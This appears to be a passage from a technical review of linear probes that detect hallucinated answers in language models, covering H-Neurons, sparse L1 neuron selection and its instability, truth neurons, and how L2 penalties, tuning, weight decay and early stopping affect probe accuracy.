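The probe was trained with answer tokens from wrong responses as positive examples and all other tokens, including answer tokens from correct responses, as negative examples. This labelling is meant to exclude neurons that are active whenever the model states an answer, right or wrong. H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights in the fitted probe.

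For testing, they sampled one response per question and balanced the right and wrong responses, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They trained only on TriviaQA but tested on TriviaQA, web questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about invented entities, such as a medicine that does not exist. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy with H-Neurons, then the accuracy with the same number of random neurons.

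| Model | H-Neurons per 1,000 neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
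| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

These results are strong for so few neurons, about 35 of 348,160 in Gemma-3-4B and about nine of 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on H-Neurons beat probes on random neurons by 7 to 20 percentage points in all 18 comparisons on ordinary questions, including those on two datasets not used to select the neurons. The same probes also scored above chance on the base models, which suggests that the signal exists before instruction tuning.

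The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where its score of 43.1% is worse than guessing. The threshold may be poorly placed, or the signal may not apply to such questions. Some other models scored high on this test, but part of the task must be easy, because random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9%. The responses that count as faithful here are presumably refusals, and it may be easier to tell a refusal from a confident answer than to tell a true answer from a false one.

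The H-Neurons results are consistent with those for random subsets. The choice of neurons should matter when a set contains only 10 to 250 from an entire model, and the medical study and NeuroActiSep both found that it did. Showing that a small set holds nearly all the available signal would require comparing it with a well-tuned dense probe, which is a much stricter test than comparing it with random sets of the same size.

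The number of neurons that an L1 probe keeps also depends on λ, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Gao and colleagues chose λ to maximise the probe's accuracy plus the model's own TriviaQA score with the selected neurons switched off. The second term favours sets whose removal does little damage, which will tend to be small. In the medical models, L1 probes kept 15% to 27% of the neurons in a single layer. Vankadaru and colleagues describe this number as a "data-driven estimate" of how many neurons a detector needs, but the estimate would change with λ.

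### Why an L1 penalty makes arbitrary choices

An L1 penalty works poorly when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is λ whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half, so it doesn't determine how the weight is divided. An L2 penalty is λ if one neuron gets all the weight but λ/2 if each gets half, so the probe divides the weight equally.

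When the neurons are similar but not identical, an L1 penalty usually settles on one of them, and a tiny difference can decide which. The algebra is simplest for linear regression, with half the mean squared error as the loss. Let two neurons with standardised activations have a correlation of ρ with each other and correlations of c₁ and c₂ with a standardised label, all positive. If c₁ is larger than both c₂ and λ, the second neuron gets a weight of exactly zero whenever

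ρ(c₁ − λ) − λ ≤ c₂ ≤ ρc₁ + (1 − ρ)λ.

Below the lower limit it gets a negative weight. The lower limit is negative in the following examples, so only the upper limit matters.

With ρ = 0.9, c₁ = 0.20 and λ = 0.19, a penalty strong enough to exclude all but the best neurons, the upper limit for excluding the second neuron is 0.199. A second neuron with a label correlation of 0.199 would drop out, even though it is practically as informative as the first. With 2,000 answers, the difference between the two measured correlations has a standard error of about 0.01, ten times the difference itself, so another sample of answers could easily reverse the choice. At λ = 0.10 the upper limit falls to 0.19, and the second neuron would stay in. The selection of neurons therefore depends more on chance in sparser solutions.

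Cavus and colleagues based their re-examination of H-Neurons on a weakness of the L1 penalty, which selects arbitrarily from groups of correlated features. They credit Zou and Hastie with showing this in 2005. Zou and Hastie's remedy was the elastic net, which combines an L1 and an L2 penalty so that correlated features tend to enter the model together.

### Re-examining H-Neurons

Cavus and colleagues applied the L1 method to Gemma 3 4B and to MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They changed the labels slightly, using a fixed text-matching rule and counting refusals as wrong answers, so their probes may partly detect refusals. They also set scikit-learn's penalty parameter C to 1 instead of tuning it.

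The small sets again predicted which answers were wrong. In Gemma, nine neurons reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, eight reached 0.974 on BioASQ, and four reached 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's sets had two to seven neurons and reached 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612 on the same datasets. In a repeat of the TriviaQA experiment, Gemma's set had ten neurons and reached 0.820.

The detection gaps that Cavus and colleagues report are not comparable with the original ones, although they conclude that theirs are larger on TriviaQA and BioASQ. Their gap of 0.311 on TriviaQA is the AUROC minus the chance level of 0.5, whereas the original gap of 0.149 is an accuracy of 76.9% minus the 62.0% that random neurons achieved. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, but the three gaps they quote match the Gemma-3-4B row of the original table.

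Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers, allows a fairer comparison because Gao and colleagues tested on balanced data. On TriviaQA, the new probe's balanced accuracy was 71.2%, somewhat below the original 76.9%, but it used nine neurons instead of about 35. The new probe scored much higher on BioASQ, as expected, since it was trained on biomedical questions and the original was trained only on TriviaQA. These results replicate detection with a few neurons but don't clearly show that it works better than in the original study.

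The selected neurons were much less distinctive than their scores suggest. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had close correlates, including every neuron selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues also resampled the training data with replacement five times and repeated the selection each time. They measured the overlap between each pair of sets as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share about six neurons.

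The selection clearly finds something real, because sets of ten neurons chosen from redrawn samples share about six, whereas two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. But samples redrawn from the same data have many answers in common, so sets chosen from entirely new answers would probably overlap less.

They also trained a probe with an L2 penalty and listed the neurons with the largest weights. Only one of the ten L1-selected neurons for TriviaQA was among the L2 probe's top ten, two of the eight for BioASQ were among its top eight, and none of the four for NQ-Open were among its top four. We would expect this if the L2 probe spreads weight across correlated neurons and the L1 probe concentrates it on one of them. The small overlap does not show that the L2 list is correct, because a large weight can also reflect noise cancellation.

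That objection also applies to the definition of H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues treat a positive weight as a sign that the neuron contributes more when the model hallucinates. Comparing each neuron's average contribution in right and wrong answers would show whether it does.

### Changing the activations of selected neurons

A probe can't show whether the neurons that predict wrong answers also cause them. To test for an effect on behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of H-Neurons by factors between 0 and 3 while the model generated text. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text in the prompt, abandon correct answers when challenged, and comply with harmful instructions. The increase was not always steady. In the sycophancy test, Gemma-3-4B's compliance rose and then fell as the factor grew.

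They conclude that H-Neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. If so, the neurons could help predict some wrong answers without encoding correctness itself. They also found that raising or lowering the neurons' activations alone was not enough to control hallucination effectively while keeping the model helpful.

Cavus and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers directly. Switching off nine H-Neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. If these neurons produced hallucinations, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%, so the choice of neurons accounts for only about one point of the 2.4-point drop. In MedGemma, accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7% when the H-Neurons were switched off, and rose to 50.4% when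 random neurons were switched off instead.

This experiment is weak evidence that H-Neurons have a special causal role. Cavus and colleagues interpret the result as a significant causal effect that random neurons do not reproduce, but their significance test compares switching off the H-Neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with switching off random neurons. In MedGemma, switching off the random set shifted accuracy by twice as much as switching off the H-Neurons.

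In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) selected neurons by their effect on the output instead of by how well they predict correctness. (This is a different team from the one behind *Inference-Time Intervention*.) They gave six models questions from TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order. They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much the probability of each answer changes as a neuron moves from a baseline value to its actual one. A truth neuron consistently raises the probability of the correct letter more than that of the incorrect letter across questions. The search included units in the attention blocks as well as feed-forward neurons.

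They found between 35 and 655 truth neurons per model. Switching off 37 of them in Llama-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while switching off 37 random neurons left it at 62.1%. The drop was statistically significant in all six models, though OLMo-2-7B was already near chance and fell only from 50.8% to 49.4%. Accuracy also fell in all six models on TriviaQA and in five on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

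These effects are much larger than those of the H-Neurons, but they may have little to do with truth. Li and colleagues selected the neurons using only questions that the model answered correctly, so the correct letter was always the one the model chose. A neuron that strengthens whatever choice the model has made would therefore also be selected as a truth neuron, and switching it off would hurt accuracy on any multiple-choice test. In three of the models, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to between 49% and 50%, as expected if the model lost its ability to choose between the letters. Running the same search on questions the model answered wrongly would distinguish the two explanations, because truth neurons should oppose the model's choice on those questions.

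Li and colleagues also did not train a classifier on these neurons' activations, so it remains unknown how well the neurons would distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### One neuron, a few neurons and a unique set

Claims about individual neurons vary in strength, and each needs its own evidence. A good score on held-out data is enough to show that one neuron predicts a label, but even a neuron with a perfect score may score lower on different data.

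Outside question answering, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, trained detectors to recognise when a model has to retrieve a domain name or IP address from a record in its prompt, which is unrelated to whether its answer is correct. Their "neurons" are single coordinates of an attention head's output. In one of their five models, a single coordinate separated the two classes perfectly (AUROC 1.000), as did the whole head. In another, the coordinate with the largest causal effect reached only 0.665, while the whole head reached 1.000.

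Kadir and colleagues then applied the trained detectors to records from a different source, with trivia questions as negative examples. Detectors that used whole attention heads kept an AUROC of at least 0.971 in all five models. Single-coordinate detectors fell below 0.5 in three of them, which means they tended to rank negative examples above positive ones. If a detector's only input shifts for an unrelated reason, it has no other inputs to compensate. The researchers ran each experiment once per model, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a fall from a useful score to below chance in three models is unlikely to be noise.

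Showing that a few neurons are *sufficient* to predict correctness requires comparing them with the best dense probe on the same answers. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that about ten well-chosen neurons can predict wrong answers far better than chance and better than ten random neurons. The best scores in the medical models and on TriviaQA required several hundred neurons.

The strongest claim is that a set is *unique*, and a high score cannot establish it. The experimenter would have to remove the selected neurons, train a new probe on the rest, and find that the score drops. Since most H-Neurons in Gemma have close correlates outside the set, the new probe would probably recover most of the signal. Selection on different datasets also suggests that the sets are not unique. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared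 none.

A few neurons recurred more often than expected by chance. Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets and in MedGemma's BioASQ set. Cavus and colleagues propose it as a target for further experiments, but caution that it may only be representative of a group of similar neurons. MedGemma is a version of Gemma, so the recurrence is not evidence that unrelated models contain an equivalent neuron.

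## What an L2 penalty does to a linear probe

An L2 penalty keeps every feature in the probe but penalises large weights. It mainly shrinks the weights on directions along which the activations barely vary, because the probe would otherwise fit chance patterns in the labels by giving those directions very large weights. The benefit depends on the strength of the penalty, which many studies leave at a default value.

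### Why an unpenalised probe has no best weights

Once a probe separates its training answers perfectly, larger weights always lower the cross-entropy. The simplest case is a single feature that equals 1 for every correct answer and −1 for every incorrect one. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 keeps raising its weight indefinitely, to about 7 after 1,000 steps and about 14 after a million.

Scaling up the weights and offset does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so misclassified answers add more to the cross-entropy. A new answer that the probe misclassifies with a score (w·h + b) of −3 adds 3.05. If the weights and offset are ten times larger, the same answer adds 30.

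The direction of the weights does converge. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the decision boundary and the nearest training answers. The direction therefore depends on the hardest training answers, which in correctness data are likely to include lucky guesses and grading errors that the probe should ignore.

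Wu and colleagues analysed this problem for Gaussian features and noisy labels, where no probe can classify every new example correctly. They proved that the cross-entropy on new examples becomes infinite if training continues to convergence, but gets close to the best possible value as the sample grows if training stops at the right time. For a broad class of such problems, any classifier that fits the training data perfectly needs exponentially many examples to reach a low error rate, while gradient descent with early stopping needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the error rate on new examples rose once the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly, so training too long worsens the probe's direction as well as its probabilities.

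Training data are often linearly separable in practice. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind *H-Neurons*) looked for a linear classifier with no training errors at each of 28 layers on six text-classification datasets. They found one in 152 of the 168 cases. They treat the test as a diagnostic, not as proof, because some fits did not converge. But failed convergence can only make the test miss a separating classifier, so the true number may be higher.

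### The penalised loss

The L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the average cross-entropy:

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ cross-entropyᵢ + (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ².

The penalty usually excludes the offset b, so the probe can still match the overall share of correct answers. Doubling the weights quadruples the penalty, while the cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so the loss has a single minimum at finite weights. For the feature that equals 1 or −1, the best weight is 5.2 with λ = 0.001, 3.4 with λ = 0.01 and 1.6 with λ = 0.1. The probe's confidence in a correct answer falls from 99% to 97% to 84%.

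At the minimum, the pull of the data on each weight exactly balances the penalty:

λw = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ.

The weights multiplied by λ are proportional to a sum of the training activations, each multiplied by the probe's error on that answer. When λ is small, the errors must therefore be small, so the probe fits the training answers closely. A larger λ allows larger errors, and more answers influence the probe's direction.

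Values of λ from different papers are often not comparable, because some researchers average the cross-entropy and others sum it, and some leave out the factor of ½. Scikit-learn multiplies the summed cross-entropy by C and adds half the sum of the squared weights, so its C corresponds to λ = 1/(nC) in the formula above. Its default of C = 1 gives λ = 0.001 for 1,000 answers and 0.0001 for 10,000. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses λ = 10, copied from earlier work. This would be an extremely strong penalty with an averaged loss, but if the loss is summed over 1,000 examples, it is equivalent to λ = 0.01 in the averaged version.

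### What the penalty does to each direction

Linear regression shows the effect of the penalty most clearly because its solution is a simple formula. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives the formula using principal components, which are perpendicular directions in activation space chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated. The first component captures as much of the variation in the data as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. A component is "loud" if the activations have a large standard deviation σ along it, and "quiet" if σ is small.

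Let zᵢ be the coordinate of answer i along one component and fᵢ its label, both shifted to average zero. Because the components are uncorrelated, the squared error splits into a separate problem for each, and the probe chooses the weight w that minimises

Σᵢ (w zᵢ − fᵢ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w (Σ zᵢ² + λ) = Σ zᵢ fᵢ. Dividing both sides by n yields

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the label. Without a penalty, the weight would be cov/σ². The penalty multiplies it by σ²/(σ² + λ/n), which is close to 1 for loud directions and close to 0 for quiet ones. A direction whose variance equals λ/n keeps half its weight.

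Without a penalty, chance correlations can give low-variance directions large weights. If a direction with standard deviation σ is unrelated to the label, its covariance with the label in a sample of n answers is typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the label's standard deviation. Dividing this by σ² gives an unpenalised weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without bound as σ approaches zero.

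For example, suppose n = 1,000 and the label has a standard deviation of 1. One loud direction, with σ = 1 and a covariance of 0.3, carries the signal. Another 900 quiet directions, with σ = 0.01, carry only noise, so each has a chance covariance of about 0.0003. The table compares no penalty with λ/n = 0.01. The last two columns give the variance that each direction adds to the probe's score.

| Direction | Weight, no penalty | Weight, with penalty | Variance added, no penalty | Variance added, with penalty |
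|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud signal | 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.09 | 0.088 |
| One quiet noise direction | 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| All 900 quiet directions | – | – | 0.9 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the noise in the score has ten times the variance of the signal. If half the answers are correct and the activations are roughly Gaussian, the noise lowers the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.55. The penalty removes almost all of the noise and reduces the signal's weight by 1%.

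This calculation underestimates the noise variance because it assumes that each low-variance direction varies as much in new answers as in the training answers. With 901 directions and only 1,000 answers, some directions vary less in the training answers than in new ones, and the probe gives them too much weight. For Gaussian activations, the exact least-squares formula gives a noise variance of about 8 instead of 0.9.

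A noise direction along which the activations vary widely (σ = 1) also adds a variance of about 0.001 without a penalty, and a penalty of λ/n = 0.01 hardly changes this. The penalty helps when the activations vary more along the signal direction than along most noise directions. It shrinks signal and noise equally when they vary by the same amount, and it suppresses a signal that varies little.

Logistic regression has no such formula, because the influence of each answer changes with its predicted probability. But for balanced classes and small weights, the solution is approximately cov/(σ²/4 + λ) when the loss is averaged and the labels are 0 and 1. The penalty therefore favours high-variance directions in the same way.

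Emneby and colleagues found that an unpenalised probe used low-variance directions in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. The activation variance along that probe's directions was 0.00000001, compared with 5.1 for a ridge probe that they chose by its effect on the network's output. They fitted the probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. The low-variance directions must have had a tiny but real covariance with the target, which the unpenalised probe magnified.

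### What happens when the penalty is very strong

As λ grows, the variance in the denominator matters less, and the weights become proportional to the covariances. Emneby and colleagues point out that the probe therefore does not simply follow the direction with the most variance, because a high-variance direction that has no covariance with the label gets no weight.

For a yes-or-no label, this limit is the difference-of-means direction. The balance equation for logistic regression shows why. When the weights are close to zero, the probe assigns every answer nearly the same probability, the overall share of correct answers ȳ. The right-hand side is then the covariance between activations and labels, which equals

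ȳ(1 − ȳ)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. A very large λ makes these weights tiny, but their direction, and so the AUROC, is that of the difference of means.

In Haufe and colleagues' terms, a stronger penalty thus moves a linear-regression probe from a *filter* towards a *pattern*, and the probe loses its ability to cancel noise. In the earlier two-neuron example, one neuron carries signal plus noise and the other carries only the same noise. Without a penalty, the probe classifies every answer correctly. It is still almost perfect at λ/n = 1, but its AUROC falls to 0.78 at λ/n = 10 and 0.56 at λ/n = 100. In the limit of an infinitely strong penalty, the probe uses only the first neuron, and its AUROC is 0.53.

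Ignoring correlations can also be an advantage. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes activations that contain a truth direction and an overlapping direction for an unrelated feature. On separable data, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the unrelated feature. The paper therefore proposes the difference of means as an alternative that needs no optimisation. The tilt helps to classify answers from the same source, but it doesn't help to find the truth direction itself.

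A stronger L2 penalty moves a logistic probe towards the difference-of-means probe, which researchers sometimes call "unregularised" because it has no λ. That label can lead them to misdiagnose why a logistic probe transfers poorly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means probe trained on textbook-style medical questions beat an L2-penalised logistic probe by 0.07 AUROC on the writing style most distant from those questions, and attributes the logistic probe's poorer transfer to the L2 penalty. It is at least as likely that the penalty was too weak, since a stronger one would have brought the logistic probe closer to the one that transferred better.

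A probe with a very strong L2 penalty matches the difference of class means exactly only if both use the same feature scaling. If the experimenter first divides each feature by its standard deviation sⱼ, the probe's weight on each original feature is proportional to the gap between class averages divided by sⱼ², rather than to the gap itself as in the plain difference of means. This scaling corrects for differences in noise between features but still ignores their correlations.

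### How many answers the probe needs

The regression formula treats the covariances and variances in the sample as given. A theory for logistic probes has to describe how unreliable these estimates are when there are about as many features as answers. Gao, Zhu and colleagues adapted such a theory from *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019). The theory assumes that the features are Gaussian and independent and have equal variance. A true direction, the "teacher", determines the probability of each label, and the penalised probe, the "student", estimates this direction from n labelled examples with p features.

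The theory splits the student's weights into a part along the true direction, of length a, and a part at right angles to it, of length o, which is entirely error. As n and p grow with n/p fixed, a and o become predictable from n/p, λ and the strength of the true signal alone. Under these assumptions, 1,000 answers with 4,000 features are about as informative as 2,000 answers with 8,000 features.

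For a given signal strength, accuracy depends only on a/o, the ratio of the probe's aligned part to its orthogonal part. If the two parts are equally long, the probe is 45° away from the true direction and would be right 75% of the time even if the labels contained no noise. If the aligned part is three times as long, the angle falls to 18° and the accuracy rises to 90%. Shrinking both parts by the same factor does not change accuracy, so a penalty helps only if it shrinks the orthogonal part by a larger factor than the aligned part. The theory predicts that a stronger penalty does not always improve accuracy.

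The same two lengths determine how reproducible a probe is. Two probes trained on separate samples share the aligned part but have different errors, so the cosine between their directions is about a²/(a² + o²), where a is the length of the aligned part and o is the length of the error. The cosine is about 0.5 when the two lengths are equal and 0.9 when the aligned part is three times as long as the error.

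Hidden states violate the assumption of independent, equally variable features, so Gao, Zhu and colleagues tested a looser prediction, that accuracy on real activations changes with n/p as the theory describes. They trained probes on six sample sizes in each of 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. A predictor based on the theory had a median correlation of 0.90 with the measured accuracies. This is fairly weak support, because almost any theory predicts that more data help. It is weaker still because they reported the best correlation over the whole grid of penalties, and because the predictor used quantities estimated from the same probes.

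### Tuned and default penalties

Researchers knew that linear probes need regularisation before they used them to judge a model's answers. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from BERT, an earlier language model, to predict the grammatical categories of German words. Their plot of cross-entropy against weight decay strength shows that the gap between training and test performance widened as the regularisation weakened.

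Immer and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by maximising the Bayesian evidence. An L2 penalty is equivalent to assuming that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution around zero, and the evidence is the probability of the training labels averaged over this distribution. The evidence is low if the distribution excludes good weights or is so broad that few of its weights fit the labels. They then gave each weight in an English probe its own strength. The strengths fell into two groups, and those in the stronger group effectively set their weights to zero.

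The main experiment in *RAPTOR* measures how much tuning λ improves the accuracy of an ordinary L2-penalised logistic regression probe. For each layer, Gao, Zhu and colleagues tried 100 penalties, from C = 0.0001 to C = 100 in scikit-learn's terms, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. The comparison probe always used λ = 1/n, which equals the default C = 1. They tested all 36 pairings of six models with six datasets and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

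At the layer with the best validation accuracy, the tuned probes averaged 86.6% on the test sets, 3.1 percentage points more than the probes with the fixed penalty and 4.0 points more than the difference of means. xRFM, a more complex nonlinear method, reached 86.4%. A well-tuned linear probe can therefore be as accurate as a nonlinear one, so an untuned linear probe is a misleading baseline.

Three of the six datasets concern truth: statements about cities, general claims (CommonClaim) and factual statements (CounterFact). The others concern sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm. The truth datasets use text from outside the model, and their labels don't show whether the model's own answers are correct. The table gives the accuracies on CounterFact, in per cent.

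| Model | Tuned λ | Fixed λ = 1/n | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.0 | 73.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 | 75.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.9 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 80.7 | 74.7 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.6 | 85.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.9 | 89.6 | 83.4 |

Tuning the penalty improved accuracy in every model, by 1.3 to 6.7 points. The difference of means also beat the fixed penalty in three models, and in all six on CommonClaim, which suggests that C = 1 was far too weak. The tuned probe was the most accurate of the three probes in every model on both datasets, so the best penalty seems to lie between the default and the extreme. But part of the difference of means' shortfall may come from using unscaled activations and a threshold halfway between the two averages.

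Across the six datasets, tuning helped most where the classes were hard to separate. The average gain was 6.3 points on CommonClaim, 5.9 on hate speech and 4.2 on CounterFact, where the fixed penalty gave average accuracies of 67% to 80%. The gain was only about one point on sentiment and sarcasm. Tuning made the probes very slightly worse on the city statements, where every method was about 99% accurate. Probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct often reach AUROCs of only 0.7 to 0.85, so their task is probably closer to the hard datasets, and we expect tuning to matter there too, although this experiment did not test it.

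Another weakness is that statements about the same subject could appear in both the training and the test data in the main experiment. When Gao, Zhu and colleagues kept each CounterFact subject in one part of the data, the tuned probe's lead over xRFM fell from 1.9 points to zero. They did not repeat the fixed-penalty comparison with these splits, so we don't know how large the gain is for new subjects.

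Tuning the penalty also made the probe's direction more reproducible. In 18 of the settings, the probes were retrained repeatedly, each time with a random 20% of the training data removed. The median cosine between the directions, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for tuned penalties, 0.81 for the fixed penalty and 0.99 for the difference of means. These values are higher than they would be for separate samples, because any two of the training sets share most of their examples. The difference of means was the most stable of the three but the least accurate, so a more stable direction does not necessarily make a more accurate probe.

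### When the penalty seems not to matter

Other studies report that changing the penalty makes little difference. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict from tables of data, not text. They trained probes on each layer of one model with C = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. In every layer, accuracy at C = 1 was within 1.2 points of accuracy at C = 0.1 and C = 10, and the sharp improvement between two late layers appeared with every penalty.

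That is enough to locate this improvement, which was their purpose. But the strongest penalty they tried, C = 0.01, gave the highest accuracy in 12 of the 13 rows of their results, which run from the model's input to its last layer. It beat the default by 3.3 points in the layer just after the improvement and by 4.9 points at the input. The best penalty may therefore be stronger than any they tried.

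A weak penalty should also do less harm when there are many more answers than features. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicts whether a model's answers are correct from measurements of its attention heads, using an L1 penalty and up to 50,000 examples. As the penalty weakens, performance levels off at a setting of 0.1. An L2 probe trained on a full hidden state with a thousand answers is a different case, because it has fewer answers than features.

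### Scaling the features and choosing λ

An L2 penalty depends on the units of each feature. If an experimenter divides a feature by 100, its weight must be 100 times larger to have the same effect, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times larger. A few coordinates of the residual stream have extreme values, for reasons that may have nothing to do with meaning, so the penalty has little effect on their weights unless the experimenter rescales the features.

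The usual remedy is to standardise the features by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Because the features remain correlated, some directions still vary much more than others. Standardising also assumes that a feature's original size is unrelated to its usefulness. If the informative features are the large ones, standardising makes them harder to find.

The averages and standard deviations must come from the training data alone. Otherwise, information from the test answers influences the probe. Both *RAPTOR* and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) guard against this. To use the probe's direction on the original activations, the experimenter divides each weight by its feature's standard deviation.

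The best λ depends on the number of answers, the noise in the labels and the strength of the signal, so it differs between layers and datasets. The experimenter tries values spread over several orders of magnitude and picks the best on validation data, again keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a single development set for this. When labels are scarce, cross-validation is better because it uses every answer for both training and validation. For ridge regression, leave-one-out cross-validation needs only one fit instead of one per answer, because the error the probe would make on an answer left out of training equals its error with that answer included, divided by (1 − ℓ), where ℓ measures how strongly the answer influences its own prediction.

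If the best penalty is at the edge of the range searched, the range is too narrow. *World Properties without World Models* tries penalties up to 1,000 for most of its ridge probes but up to 100,000 for those on transformer activations.

The choice of λ also depends on the metric used. AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, so selecting by AUROC can lead to a strong penalty that leaves all the probabilities close to the average. Cross-entropy also measures calibration. Gao, Zhu and colleagues used accuracy and resolved ties in favour of the stronger penalty. They then retrained the probe on the combined training and validation data and lowered λ in proportion to the increase in n, which kept C constant. With any metric, the selected λ is the best one for data like the validation set, and a different λ may suit a new dataset.

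### Weight decay

Many researchers train probes with the same software as neural networks and set a "weight decay" instead of λ. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With plain gradient descent and a step size η, this is the same as an L2 penalty. The gradient of the penalty is λw, so a step becomes

w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg,

where g is the gradient of the cross-entropy.

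Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. If λw is part of the gradient, Adam divides it as well, so weights with large gradients shrink more slowly. The penalised loss is still the same, so a linear probe trained to convergence reaches the same minimum as with any other method. The variant AdamW applies the shrinkage separately, after the division, and so no longer minimises the L2-penalised loss. If training uses all the data at each step and runs to convergence, AdamW's decay caps the size of each weight at about 1/λ. With a decay of 0.01 the cap is about 100, which hardly restricts a probe on standardised features.

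In short training runs, the decay has even less effect. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, tested attention probes, which learn how much each token should count. It trained them with AdamW for 500 steps and used cross-validation to compare weight decays of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, a common default, the largest decay would shrink a weight by only about 5% over the run, so most of the regularisation would come from stopping after 500 steps.

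EleutherAI also trained probes on the average of all token activations and found that they generally did better with L-BFGS, an algorithm suited to smooth problems such as logistic regression, than with AdamW. It did not investigate why. AdamW may not have converged, or the same decay values may have regularised the probes differently. Fitting a linear probe with an explicit L2 penalty and a standard solver avoids this ambiguity, because the result depends only on the data and λ.

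### Early stopping and fewer dimensions

Early stopping works much like a penalty, because gradient descent learns loud directions first. In linear regression with weights that start at zero, the weight on a principal component after t steps is the unpenalised weight multiplied by

1 − (1 − ησ²)ᵗ.

In the example with 900 quiet directions, 200 gradient descent steps of size 0.5 give the loud direction almost its full weight and each quiet direction 1% of its unpenalised weight. A penalty of λ/n = 0.01 has almost the same effect. In general, stopping after t steps of size η resembles a penalty with λ/n of about 1/(ηt).

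The match is looser for logistic regression. Wu and colleagues proved that for each stopping time there is an L2 penalty whose solution points within 45° of the early-stopped one, with a length that differs by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. An angle of 45° is large, so the two probes may rank answers quite differently. Their guarantees for early stopping assume an ideal stopping time that depends on the unknown true weights, but in practice the experimenter has to choose the stopping time on validation data, just like λ.

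Another option is to reduce the number of features before training. Keeping only the first k principal components leaves the weights on high-variance directions unchanged and sets the rest to zero, whereas an L2 penalty shrinks weights gradually. Dropping components carries the same risk as a strong penalty, since a low-variance direction may contain the signal or help cancel noise. Partial least squares uses the labels to choose directions that have a high covariance with the target. If it keeps only one, that is the covariance direction, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference between the class means.

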